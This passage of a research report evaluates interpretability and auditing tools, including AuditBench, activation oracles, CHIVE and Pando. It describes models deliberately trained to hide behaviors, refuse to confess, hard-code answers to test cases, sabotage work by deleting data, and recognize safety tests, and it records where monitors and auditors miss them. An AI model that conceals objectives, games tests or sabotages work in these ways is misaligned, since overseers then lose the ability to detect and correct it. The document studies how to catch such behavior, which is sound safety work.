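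The game also can't isolate what the SAEs contributed, because the losing team lacked weights and training data as well as SAEs. Four teams would be too few to show an effect even if the researchers had assigned access at random. The three teams with training data won and the one without it lost, but that split has a p-value of 0.25 under Fisher's exact test. Both teams with SAEs won, as did one of the two without them (p = 1).

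Anthropic considers access to the training data crucial and advises against drawing strong conclusions from how the teams compared. The researchers also checked whether the winning team had needed an SAE. They put the same sentence about "concerning behaviors" into a semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query. The search found the documents about reward models just as well. An ordinary search of the training data would therefore have been enough, although the SAE had seemed to extract something the model was hiding.

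A second check was more favorable to SAEs. An auditor who wants to know why the model put chocolate in an omelette could search the training data for that recipe, but would only find more recipes. The features active while the model writes the recipe include some about reward models' mistakes, and switching those features on and off showed that they contributed to the model adding chocolate. SAEs can therefore provide evidence that a search of the data misses, although nobody knows how much this would have helped the four teams.

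More games would answer that question, but they are hard to run. If SAEs raised the success rate from 50% to 80%, researchers would need roughly 40 teams with SAEs and 40 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few people have the necessary skills, and once they learn the answer they can't play that game again. The researchers would have to recruit new teams or train a new model, and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic described training this one as a "multi-month, somewhat difficult project".

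### Replacing the teams with agents

An investigator agent, a language model that uses tools to carry out a long investigation by itself, can repeat a game because each run starts without any memory of the last one. In July 2025, Anthropic researchers gave an investigator agent the game that the human teams had played. The agent could talk to the model it was investigating, search the training data and use interpretability tools.

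The agent won in 13% of its runs. It tended to stick to its early hypotheses, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. The human result is too imprecise for a close comparison, but 13% is below its interval and 42% is well inside it. Both of the agent's rates may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers had used the same game to develop it.

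Repetition matters most when a tool's effect is small. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) applies a new tool to the same model. The tool, a natural language autoencoder, turns activations, the numbers that make up a model's internal activity, into a paragraph of text. A second model reconstructs the activations from that paragraph, and training rewards paragraphs that make the reconstruction accurate.

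This time the agents had no access to the training data, so they could not identify the objective by finding documents that revealed it. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), they identified it in 12% to 15% of runs with the new tool and in less than 3% without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. Reliably distinguishing 3% from 13% takes more than 100 runs in each group, which is feasible for software agents but not for teams of experts.

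The comparison isolates the tool's contribution, which the human game could not do. But it covers only one model, and the agents failed at least 85% of the time. The paragraphs can also be wrong. One included the false claim that a text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods.

### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

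*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a tool works on more than one model. It includes 56 target models built from the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some behaviors, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in certain contexts. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and another subtly favors Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

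The researchers planted each behavior by training models either on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder method, which showed them examples of evasive answers, or a stronger one, which also penalized confessions. This gave four models for each behavior. Training them not to confess was necessary because, in Sheshadri and colleagues' earlier version of the benchmark, models trained on documents initially confessed on about 51% of test prompts. The stronger method reduced this to about 2%.

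The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one additional tool. Each run had four steps:

1. The agent investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens.
2. It narrows its findings to ten guesses about the hidden behavior.
3. Another language model compares the guesses with the true behavior.
4. The run counts as a success if any of the ten is right.

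The researchers repeated this 16 times for every model and configuration, or 896 runs per configuration.

Seven of the additional tools were black-box tools, which use only the model's inputs and outputs. Six of these were basic and "scaffolded" versions of three methods for getting text out of the model. Prefilling starts the model's answer with words that the agent chooses. User sampling makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Text completion makes the model continue ordinary text outside any conversation. In the scaffolded versions, a helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts and the agent receives all the results. The seventh tool, Petri, holds many test conversations with the model and summarizes the most worrying ones.

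The other five were white-box tools, which read or change the model's internal activity. They were SAEs, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens. Steering adds a fixed pattern to the model's activity to push the model towards a trait such as honesty. The logit lens shows which words the model would predict if it stopped processing at an earlier layer.

| What the agent had in addition to chat | Runs that found the behavior |
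|---|---|
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Any of these three tools without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three tools with a helper model did best overall. Without the helper, the same tools were no better than chat alone, so the improvement came from the large supply of varied prompts.

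White-box tools helped mainly on easier targets. The next table compares the average of all five with chat alone.

| How the researchers trained the target | Effect of white-box tools |
|---|---|
| Documents, milder training against confession | 6.7 points better |
| Conversations, milder training | Less than 1 point either way |
| Documents, stronger training | 3.5 points worse |
| Conversations, stronger training | 3.8 points worse |

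Steering towards honesty accounts for part of the losses. It scored 13 points below chat across all the models, which alone lowers a five-tool average by two to three points. Activation oracles and the other kind of steering did best, each beating chat on 8 of the 14 behaviors. SAEs and the logit lens were of little use on any type of target.

The researchers also developed their tools on 12 of the target models, all with the milder training, and included these models in the main results. Some of the advantage on easier targets may therefore come from tuning the tools to those models.

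How the researchers planted the behaviors affected the black-box results even more. Text completion with a helper found 87% and 83% of the behaviors in the two groups of models trained on documents. Its overall figure of 58% implies an average of only about 31% on models trained on conversations. A model trained on documents about its own behavior is likely to produce similar documents when asked to continue a text. On the hardest group, trained on conversations and with the stronger training against confession, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the 12 did worse than chat. A benchmark containing only models trained on documents would have made several tools look far better than they are.

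A single behavior can be just as misleading. One model was skeptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with SAEs, because some of the active features concerned regulation and AI governance. Reporting only those two results would make SAEs look strong, but activation oracles succeeded in 14 runs, and two of the black-box tools with a helper succeeded in 15. This was also one of the models the researchers had used to tune their tools.

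*Pando* tested a different kind of model and also found SAEs unhelpful. Agents had to work out which of ten inputs each model's decision rule used. For each input, the researchers calculated how often an agent gave a higher score to a case where the rule used that input than to a case where it didn't. Agents with SAEs averaged 50% to 51%, the same as guessing. With two methods based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes, the figure was above 79% for every input. The poor results for SAEs therefore don't extend to every tool that uses a model's internals.

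An agent that makes one right guess and nine wrong ones gets full marks on AuditBench, and the benchmark includes no models without hidden behaviors on which to count false alarms. A tool could therefore raise an agent's score by prompting it to make more varied guesses, even if the agent gets no better at telling true suspicions from false ones. The 896 runs per configuration cover only 14 behaviors, so their average is precise for those behaviors but much less certain for others.

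Agents have a practical advantage over human auditors, who cannot repeat an experiment once they have seen the answers. Sheshadri and colleagues needed this advantage when they checked the benchmark's transcripts and found that many targets with the stronger training sometimes continued after their answer and wrote the user's reply as well. A fault in the training data had caused this, so they corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all the experiments.

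### Why useful evidence may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without an investigator. They ran it on a fixed set of prompts and had a language model judge whether the output contained evidence of the hidden behavior. Tools that did well on this test often failed to make the agent more successful. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three causes.

Agents that had basic text completion did not use it at all in two-thirds of their runs. On models trained on documents, these agents found only about 15% of the behaviors that text completion with a helper reliably revealed. They also used prefilling badly, often starting the model's answer with words it would probably have produced anyway.

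Some tools misled the agents. Under honesty steering, models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agents followed these false leads. Petri's default scenarios mostly concern sabotage, which few of the hidden behaviors involve. Agents that read Petri's summaries tested the target about a third as often as agents with only chat, and half of them used those tests to check ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. Petri did help agents identify a model that defers to users even when they are wrong. They succeeded in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone. But for a model that cares strongly about animal welfare, successes fell from 60 with chat alone to 37 with Petri.

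The agents sometimes saw relevant evidence but failed to form the right hypothesis. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only gave the expected answers to the test cases. The SAE showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the answer, but the agents responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another target grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agents mistook it for flattery.

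The test without an investigator is easier partly because, in one version, the judge is told the hidden behavior in advance. The judge only has to recognize evidence of it, while an investigator has to think of the explanation first. Researchers have the same advantage when they demonstrate a tool on a flaw they already know about.

People, like agents, can miss the right answer even when a tool's output contains it. Most of the data scientists in the first study by Kaur and colleagues overlooked a false spike that their displays showed accurately, and the experts whom Naqvi and colleagues observed skimmed most of the SHAP plots.

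But experts may need a different remedy than agents. A helper model solved much of the agents' underuse by writing their prompts, but an expert who skims a plot because she trusts her own hypothesis might also skim a longer list of results.

### Activation oracles

Activation oracles show how much a tool's apparent value depends on who is using it and for what. An activation oracle is a language model that researchers have trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, use one as follows:

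1. Run the target model on a prompt and record its activations.
2. Give the oracle a question, such as what the secret word is, with placeholders in front of it.
3. Add the recorded activations to the oracle's own activity at the placeholders.
4. Read the oracle's answer.

If h is the oracle's activity at a placeholder and v is the recorded activation, the third step replaces h with

h + |h| × v/|v|,

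where |h| and |v| are the lengths of the two lists of numbers, treated as vectors. This scales the recorded activation to the same size as the oracle's own activity, so neither drowns out the other.

The researchers tested the oracles on models with known secrets. In one task, 20 models had each learned to help users guess a secret word without saying it. The oracles named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another task, the model followed a coded instruction in its prompt while concealing it. The oracles recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. On two of three such tasks, the oracles matched or beat the best black-box method, which was to have the model complete a user's message beginning with words such as "The secret is".

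These results show that the oracle could extract information missing from the text. But the researchers wrote the questions knowing what kind of secret each model had, so no user had to decide what to ask. AuditBench is a harder test in this respect because the agent has to work out the behavior from general descriptions of the model's activity. Activation oracles were among the best white-box tools on AuditBench, but did worse than the black-box tools with a helper.

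Researchers who tried the oracles on their own problems were less satisfied. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes tests on the language model Qwen 3. Of 77 answers about what the model was doing as it worked through mathematics, physics and logic problems, a language model judged 49.4% vague or generic. Others were specific but wrong.

The same researchers suspected that the oracle got some answers right through text inversion, which means reconstructing the words near an activation and answering from those. About 600,000 of its roughly one million training examples had trained it to do almost exactly that. To test this, the researchers gave the model pairs of problems, one complete and one missing essential information, and picked out 54 pieces of its reasoning that were worded identically in both cases, such as "No, because it's a". The oracle should have been able to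 use the activations to distinguish the two cases, but it gave the same classification for 53 of the 54 pieces and never identified the missing information.

The oracle did better in other tests. When the researchers steered the model slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change before it was visible in the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) responds to text inversion with new training questions that are hard to answer from the nearby words. But someone choosing a tool in 2025 based on the secret-word results would not have known how often its answers would be vague. *Would this change your answer?* found that tools that read activations did not help agents predict behaviors found in ordinary use.

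### Whether an agent's uplift predicts an expert's

When a tool helps an agent find more hidden behaviors, its output must contain something useful, which a satisfaction interview can't show. It is less clear whether an expert would benefit as much, because agents and experts have different strengths. An agent can read thousands of feature descriptions, while a person would have to sample them, so a tool with a very long output might help only the agent. But the 2025 investigator agent had trouble keeping track of a long investigation, which its developers noted is not a typical human problem. A tool that summarizes might therefore help an agent with something an expert can already do.

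A failure with agents is weaker evidence, because it may depend on how researchers packaged the tool. The winning researcher in the human game chose what to say to the model and then searched its SAE features. AuditBench's agents received a fixed list of SAE features from 50 general prompts and could not request others. Claude Haiku 4.5 did poorly with this list, but an expert with a searchable browser might still do well. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that packaging may matter less as agents improve.

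Agents can also be hard to blind. A new run has no memory of earlier runs, but a model trained after a game was published may have been trained on the solution. Results vary between runs too. An agent wrote analysis code for *Pando* and ran a quick test of it on four models, where identical code scored 83.5% once and 77.3% the next time. A comparison based on a few runs can therefore be as unreliable as one based on a few experts.

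The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from Anthropic's own safety checks. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and included two benign models. Petri produced about 2,100 test conversations, along with scores and a summary report for each model. Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to identify the saboteurs without knowing which they were.

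He classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. Random guessing would get all five right one time in 32, or one time in ten if the guesser knew that there were three saboteurs. The agent's reports and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs.

The agent had nearly always flagged the sabotage correctly in its summaries of individual conversations. It lost this information when it combined thousands of summaries, because even the benign models misbehaved fairly often. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. The agent would have caught all three without him if the benign models had behaved as well as the version of Claude then in public use. The test was also easy in one important way, because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide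 what they were doing.

A human with an agent therefore did better than the agent alone, but this is weak evidence about interpretability tools because Petri only examines behavior, nobody audited the models without it, and there was only one human auditor. Neither this study nor AuditBench measured how much the same interpretability tool helped both people and agents. To find out whether the tools that help agents most also help people most, researchers would have to test several tools with both groups on the same models.

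## Checking whether planted-behavior results carry over to ordinary behavior

An auditing game has a known answer because researchers altered the model to plant a behavior in it. That alteration may make the behavior unusually easy to find. If so, a tool could succeed in every game and still fail on behavior that arose in ordinary training, which is the kind auditors most want to understand.

### The traces that narrow training leaves

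Researchers usually plant a behavior by training a finished model further on data about one subject. *Narrow finetuning is different* (Cloud and Slocum, 2025) argues that this narrow training differs from the broad training AI companies do. What the model learns may be more fragile, and the data covers too little to correct odd changes in the rest of its behavior. Concepts from the narrow data may also become active in unrelated contexts.

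That last difference matters most for interpretability tools. Slocum planted false facts in models, hoping to use them as test cases for auditing, but the models brought up the facts in conversations only loosely related to them. Two other researchers applied the logit lens and found words related to a planted fact in the model's activity before anyone had asked about the fact. Almost any tool that lists what is active inside such a model would reveal the fact.

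Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, measured how visible these traces are in 33 narrowly trained models. Most had learned false facts, while others gave harmful advice, kept a secret word or had a fondness for cats. The method has four steps:

1. Run the original model and the narrowly trained one on the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text.
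2. At each of the first five tokens, subtract the original model's activations from the trained model's.
3. Average the differences over all the texts.
4. Translate the average into words, or add it to the trained model's activity and see what the model writes.

The web text had nothing to do with the planted behaviors, but the averages often revealed them. With the difference added, the cat-loving model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with "a cozy cat coffee". An agent given such results and allowed five questions to the models identified the general subject of the training for 91% of them. The best agent without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. Details were harder to recover. The agent with the results scored at least 4 out of 5 for 30% of the models, and the agent without them did so for 1%.

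Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting, because every example in the narrow data concerns the same subject and a model can therefore reduce its errors by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they took the direction in which the trained model's activity differed from the original model's, and replaced the trained model's activity along that direction with the original's. All three models they tried became worse at predicting the narrow data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text.

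The broad training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot left few or no such traces. This is good evidence for the objection, though it doesn't show that bad habits learned in broad training can't be detected. A method that looks for one subject shared by all the data would find little in data that covers thousands of subjects, even if the model had also learned something specific and harmful.

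The objection also has limits that Cloud and Slocum acknowledge. Some companies let customers train models on narrow data and deploy them, and a tool that reads the traces would be valuable for checking those models. A future model secretly working against its developers might also have that aim active in unrelated conversations, much as a planted fact is.

### The same behavior planted in different ways

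Mixing ordinary text into the narrow data seemed a simple remedy. In the experiments by Minder and colleagues, adding one ordinary document for every ten narrow ones made the traces much weaker. With equal amounts of each, agents no longer averaged more than 2 out of 5, although some models also learned the false facts less well.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, found that this remedy is unreliable. They planted three harmless behaviors in two models of about a billion parameters each: repeating false facts about baking cakes, favoring Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever military topics came up. Of their seven training methods, three trained a finished model on one kind of data each: demonstrations of the behavior, documents that expressed it indirectly, or pairs of better and worse answers. Three others used the same kinds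 of data mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data.

The seventh method, integrated training, was meant to be more realistic. All the training data for one of the models, OLMo 2, is public, so the researchers could repeat one of its original training stages with the behavior included. For the cake and submarine models, the altered or added examples made up only about 2% of the data.

A model that shows a behavior more often is easier to catch, whatever the training method, so the researchers adjusted the training until all the versions of a behavior appeared about equally often. On prompts meant to trigger them, the false baking facts appeared in roughly 30% of answers, Italian food in 12% and submarines in 75%. On unrelated prompts, none appeared in more than 1% of answers from the models in the main analysis. AuditBench did not match its models in this way, so some of the large differences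 between its model groups may reflect how strongly they showed the behavior.

Even with matched rates, the training method made a large difference. For every behavior, models with integrated training were the hardest or nearly the hardest to read with activation oracles and steering. The logit lens, however, did better on the integrated Italian-food model than on some of the others. Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the behavior harder to detect in two, easier in two, and about the same in four.

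The researchers then trained clean models on the planted models' answers (distillation). Activation oracles led an investigator to the behavior 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models but only 16.3% of the time in the distilled models, even though both showed the behavior at similar rates. One possible reason for the drop is that the distilled models were trained only on another model's ordinary-sounding answers, not on the artificial training data.

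Chance differences between training runs probably don't explain these results. Shuffling the training data barely changed the scores, although the researchers checked this only for the cake models, which were hard to read anyway. Changing how they wrote the training data had a larger effect. Submarine models trained on AI-written examples were harder to read than those trained on examples adapted from existing data.

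Distillation makes a planted behavior less visible, which makes the test harder but not necessarily more realistic, because behaviors in commercial models may arise differently. Integrated training is closer to what companies do, but it reproduces only one stage of their process, with small models and harmless behaviors. The study shows that a tool's results on one model with a planted behavior are a poor guide to its results on another. Researchers can find out how well a tool works on behavior nobody planted only by testing it on such behavior.

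### Finding the cause of an ordinary mistake

The difficulty with ordinary behavior is that nobody knows the right answer in advance. *Would this change your answer?*, published in August 2026, gets around this by experiment. It introduces CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a largely automatic procedure with four steps:

1. **Sample.** Give a model thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collect 30 responses to each.
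2. **Flag.** Have a second AI model read the responses, pick out unexpected behavior that occurs at least 30% of the time, and write a yes-or-no question that detects it.
3. **Edit.** Have an agent change the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, collect 30 new responses each time, and use the same question to measure how often the behavior occurs.
4. **Verify.** Have a judge score how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and drop the weak cases.

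One investigation began when Google's open model Gemma 3 27B was explaining an animation program that contained a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down, and adds the second. With 10 and 2, the first part gives 0 to 9, so the result is 2 to 11. Gemma usually described the range as if "max" were the upper limit. The agent tried several edits.

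| Change to the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 26 of 30 (87%) |
| Both names replaced, with "a" and "b" | 1 of 30 (3%) |
| Only "max" replaced, with "a" | 17% |
| Only "min" replaced, with "offset" | 7% |
| Names changed to "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Comment added to explain what each number does | 73% |
| Function shown without the rest of the program | 93% |

The names misled the model, mostly when they appeared as a pair. The last row rules out the surrounding program as the cause, though a reader of the original conversation might reasonably have suspected it.

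CHIVE turns such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and the researchers leave out anything in between. Renaming both inputs changed the error rate by 83 points, so that claim is true. The gap between the thresholds is sensible with batches of 30. If a behavior occurs half the time, the difference between two batches has a standard error of about 13 points, so a change of 15 points could easily be noise, while one of 50 almost certainly isn't. The false claims are still plausible, because the agent had chosen to test each idea.

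### Three tools that added nothing to the transcript

The researchers then tested whether interpretability tools help an agent tell true claims from false ones. In the baseline condition, the agent saw only the conversation and the claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In the other conditions, it could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or an SAE up to five times.

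The table shows results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each score is the chance that the agent gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen true claim than to a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Agent | Transcript only | Activation oracle | Natural language autoencoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
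| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any agent's score, and two clearly lowered Gemini's. The tools also did not help Claude Opus 4.8 investigate a second model, Qwen3-8B. The agents might have used the tools poorly, so the researchers varied how many times the agents consulted them and had another AI model spend a night improving each tool's instructions. Neither change improved the results.

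The tools did change the agents' answers. In one case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on the video site Twitch, but the user hadn't named a streamer. Gemma chose "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of a different function. Changing that default stopped Gemma from choosing "xqc". The natural language autoencoder produced paragraphs about famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the agent, which had answered correctly without the tool, wrongly concluded that the default didn't matter.

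The autoencoder's output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but hardly ever stated that one caused the other. An AI judge found an explicit statement of the cause for only 3 of 479 true claims. Vaguer hints were common, but the agent could get almost all of the same information from the conversation. The lack of causal statements is understandable, because the tool's training doesn't require its paragraphs to be true or to state what caused what.

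All three kinds of tool had helped in auditing games. *Would this change your answer?* attributes the contrast with ordinary behavior to where the cause of the behavior lies. Narrow training makes a planted behavior show up as something foreign to the conversation, such as a secret word nobody has mentioned, so an auditor can look for whatever doesn't belong. The cause of an ordinary mistake is often in the prompt, where the agent can already see it.

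That explanation is plausible, but the two kinds of test also differ in their task. The task in an auditing game is to find what a model is hiding, while the task in CHIVE is to predict which edit would change a behavior that is already visible. The tools might have failed at CHIVE's task even on models with planted behaviors. Running that task on narrowly trained models would distinguish between the two explanations.

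### How far the negative result extends

The agents could read the model's activity but not alter it. They also couldn't edit the prompt, because that would have run the experiment whose outcome they had to predict. The results therefore provide no evidence about tools that intervene on the model, such as steering. It is also unclear how well anyone could have done, since some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit.

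Nobody has run the test with people. The predictors were software that handles long conversations well. An expert who reads less thoroughly might gain more from a tool that points to the relevant passage, or might be misled as Gemini was.

The prediction task is also a proxy, because anyone who can run the model can answer CHIVE's questions without a tool by making the edit and seeing what happens. Tools are most valuable where no such check exists, for example when auditors want to know whether a model behaved well only because it had recognized a safety test. According to Anthropic, natural language autoencoders showed signs of such recognition on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. No experiment can confirm these figures directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could only check them indirectly, by rewriting the tests to be more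 realistic, and found that the signs became rarer.

Natural language autoencoders appear to have helped explain at least one behavior that nobody planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language, such as Russian. The tool's output suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the responses had not.

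The tool may not have been necessary, however. *Would this change your answer?* gave two older Claude models descriptions of this case and three other published ones, and asked for five possible causes of each. For every case, each model named the published cause among its first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have made the causes easier to guess. A guess still needs evidence, and the tool's output may have given the researchers a reason to pursue one idea first. But the cases don't show that the tool found causes nobody would have thought of without it.

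### When a tool does reveal the cause

*Pando* plants behavior in 720 models that make yes-or-no decisions about buying a car, choosing a film or breaking a safety policy. Each model follows a hidden rule that depends on one to four of its ten inputs, such as a car's color or horsepower. But traces of the training subject are nearly useless for finding the rule, because knowing that a model was trained on cars doesn't reveal which inputs matter.

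The benchmark also controls how much an agent could learn without a tool. Each agent sees a model's decisions on the same ten random cases and has to predict the model's decisions on 90 others. Some models have learned to explain their decisions truthfully, some give no explanation, and some confidently cite inputs that the rule doesn't use. Without this control, a tool might get credit for information that an agent could have gotten by asking the model.

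*Pando* expresses the point as a limit. Let I be the information that a tool's output adds about the model's next decision, beyond the known decisions, the model's own explanation and the new case itself. The best possible accuracy with the tool can exceed the best possible accuracy without it by at most

√(I/2).

If the output adds no information, I is zero, and not even a perfect user could benefit from it.

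The table shows the percentage of decisions that agents predicted correctly. Only the agents in the second row saw the model's explanation.

| What the agent had besides ten decisions | Models with no explanation | Truthful models | Misleading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
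| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any tool. When they didn't, the only consistent improvement, a modest three to five points, came from gradients and relevance patching, a related method that scores how much each input contributed to the decision. SAEs, the logit lens and circuit tracing, which maps the paths information takes through the network, gave no reliable improvement.

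When agents saw only three known decisions, relevance patching was about ten points better than no tool for models that gave no explanation or a misleading one. This advantage shrank as agents saw more decisions, up to 50. A tool tested only with very few examples could therefore look more useful than it would be to an auditor who can question the model freely.

An analysis of the car models suggests why most of the tools failed. The researchers measured how much of the variation in a tool's scores depended on whether the rule used an input. The share was 56% for relevance patching, 19% for gradients and only 2% for the logit lens, where 47% of the variation depended on which input was being scored. Relevance patching therefore showed what affected the decision. The logit lens mostly showed what the text was about, which resembles the problem in CHIVE, where the tools' output described the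 conversation but not the cause of the behavior. CHIVE did not test gradient methods, so it is unknown whether they would do better on ordinary behavior.

*Pando* uses only one small model, and its rules are far tidier than most real behavior. It also picks cases at random, whereas a real auditor would choose revealing ones. Even relevance patching was only about 61% accurate on rules that used four inputs. An AI agent spent over 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the results, but gained just one or two points over relevance patching.

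### Claims that each kind of test can support

A successful planted test is evidence that a tool can help reveal one kind of behavior planted in one way. Researchers can support a broader claim by planting the behavior with several methods, matching how often the models show it, and including models that learned it through distillation. They should also report whether the tool needed the original model for comparison. The best results in the experiments by Szablewski and colleagues generally required that comparison.

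Results on planted behavior don't support the claim that the tool explains ordinary mistakes. To support that claim, researchers need a second test on behavior nobody planted. The test should compare using the tool with reading the transcript alone. CHIVE makes this affordable because each investigation costs about $1.90 in fees for the investigating AI model.

CHIVE can't replace tests on planted behavior, because it has the opposite bias. It selects behavior that a change to the prompt can explain, so a tool gets no credit for revealing something the prompt doesn't contain, such as a hidden objective the model learned in training. Planting the objective is still the only practical way to know the right answer in such cases.

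In these tests, natural language autoencoders helped agents discover a concealed objective in one specially trained model, but did not help agents predict which edits would change the ordinary behavior of two other models.

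## Designing a study when few experts are available

A tool built for meteorologists has to work for meteorologists. Researchers can run a software agent thousands of times, but only a handful of meteorologists may know the relevant weather model and have a day free for a study. Even common kinds of expert are hard to recruit, as Naqvi and colleagues found when they looked for data scientists.

Online workers are easier to find, but they can't always stand in for experts. Almost anyone can recognize a planted trigger such as a strawberry, but few people can judge whether a pattern in cloud data makes physical sense. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* excluded 18 papers because the participants, such as people with no medical background evaluating breast cancer predictions, lacked the knowledge the task required.

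Smith and Little (2018), in *Small is beautiful*, argue more generally that a few participants can be better than many if each provides a large number of observations. Vision researchers often publish results from two or three people, and Hermann Ebbinghaus discovered his law of forgetting by testing only himself. In such work, each person is a complete experiment, and each additional person is a replication. A larger sample would not fix a vague measure or a badly controlled task.

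This argument only partly applies to expert studies. Vision researchers measure precise quantities such as contrast, and they tend to get similar results from different people. An expert who spends most of an hour on each model might provide only eight observations in a day. *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* explains that more observations of one person give a study more power to detect an effect in that person, but only repeating the study with other people can show that the effect is general.

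A shortage of experts doesn't make a small study more reliable. Small studies often miss real effects and, according to *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments*, tend to exaggerate the ones they detect. Researchers with a small panel should therefore learn as much as they can from each expert and make only modest claims about people outside the panel.

### Following experts through their own work

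In *Strategies for Evaluating Information Visualization Tools* (2006), Shneiderman and Plaisant proposed a method for evaluating tools used by experts whose work is open-ended. They pointed out that such experts may return to the same data for weeks and answer questions they didn't have at the start. Important discoveries are so rare that a researcher is unlikely to be watching when one happens.

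Their method is the multi-dimensional in-depth long-term case study, or MILC. It combines observation, interviews, surveys and automatic logs, and the researchers work closely with the experts, almost as assistants. A modest version follows three to five experts for several weeks to several months while they work on their own problems. The main steps are:

1. Record how the experts do the work now.
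2. Decide what would count as success, such as submitting a scientific paper.
3. Train the experts, and log which features they use and how often.
4. Visit often at first and less often later, and give the experts a log book for problems and insights.
5. Encourage them to use whatever tool suits the task best, so that they don't use the new one just to please its makers.
6. Report failures as well as successes.

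In one example, five people agreed to use a data analysis tool for up to six weeks, with an hour of the researchers' time each week. Two dropped out. The other three, a biologist, a statistician and a meteorologist, all made what Shneiderman and Plaisant call important discoveries, such as a link between a gene and body composition. But the researchers had given them extra help and changed the software on request. Shneiderman and Plaisant acknowledge that an expert's success is often hard to trace to a tool, because colleagues' results and new ideas contribute too.

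The Human-Computer Interaction Lab (HCIL) at the University of Maryland developed MILC studies and has since used them in several doctoral theses. HCIL's *Using MILC Studies for Evaluation* describes a variant called "chauffeur mode", in which a researcher operates the software for the expert. Researchers can then start the study without fixing every usability problem, but they have to report that they used this mode, because a skilled operator may also contribute to the analysis.

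*LSTMVis* (2016) adapted the method to an interpretability tool that displays the internal states of recurrent neural networks, which process text one word at a time. Its developers released it publicly and followed its use for 300 days, which gave them evidence that interviews on launch day could not have provided. The website had about 19,500 page views, and more than 95 people copied the code to modify it. However, only about 10% of users tried the online demo, and most of those stayed with the datasets from the introductory video. A genomics researcher used the tool to debug a model and noticed that one layer was using very few of its available states.

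Months of use still don't show whether people's conclusions are correct, because a user who never checks a false belief about a model could hold it that whole time. *LSTMVis* says that the tool "cannot confirm or deny" a hypothesis. When the display suggested that a language model distinguished noun phrases from verb phrases, the developers checked this with a separate analysis.

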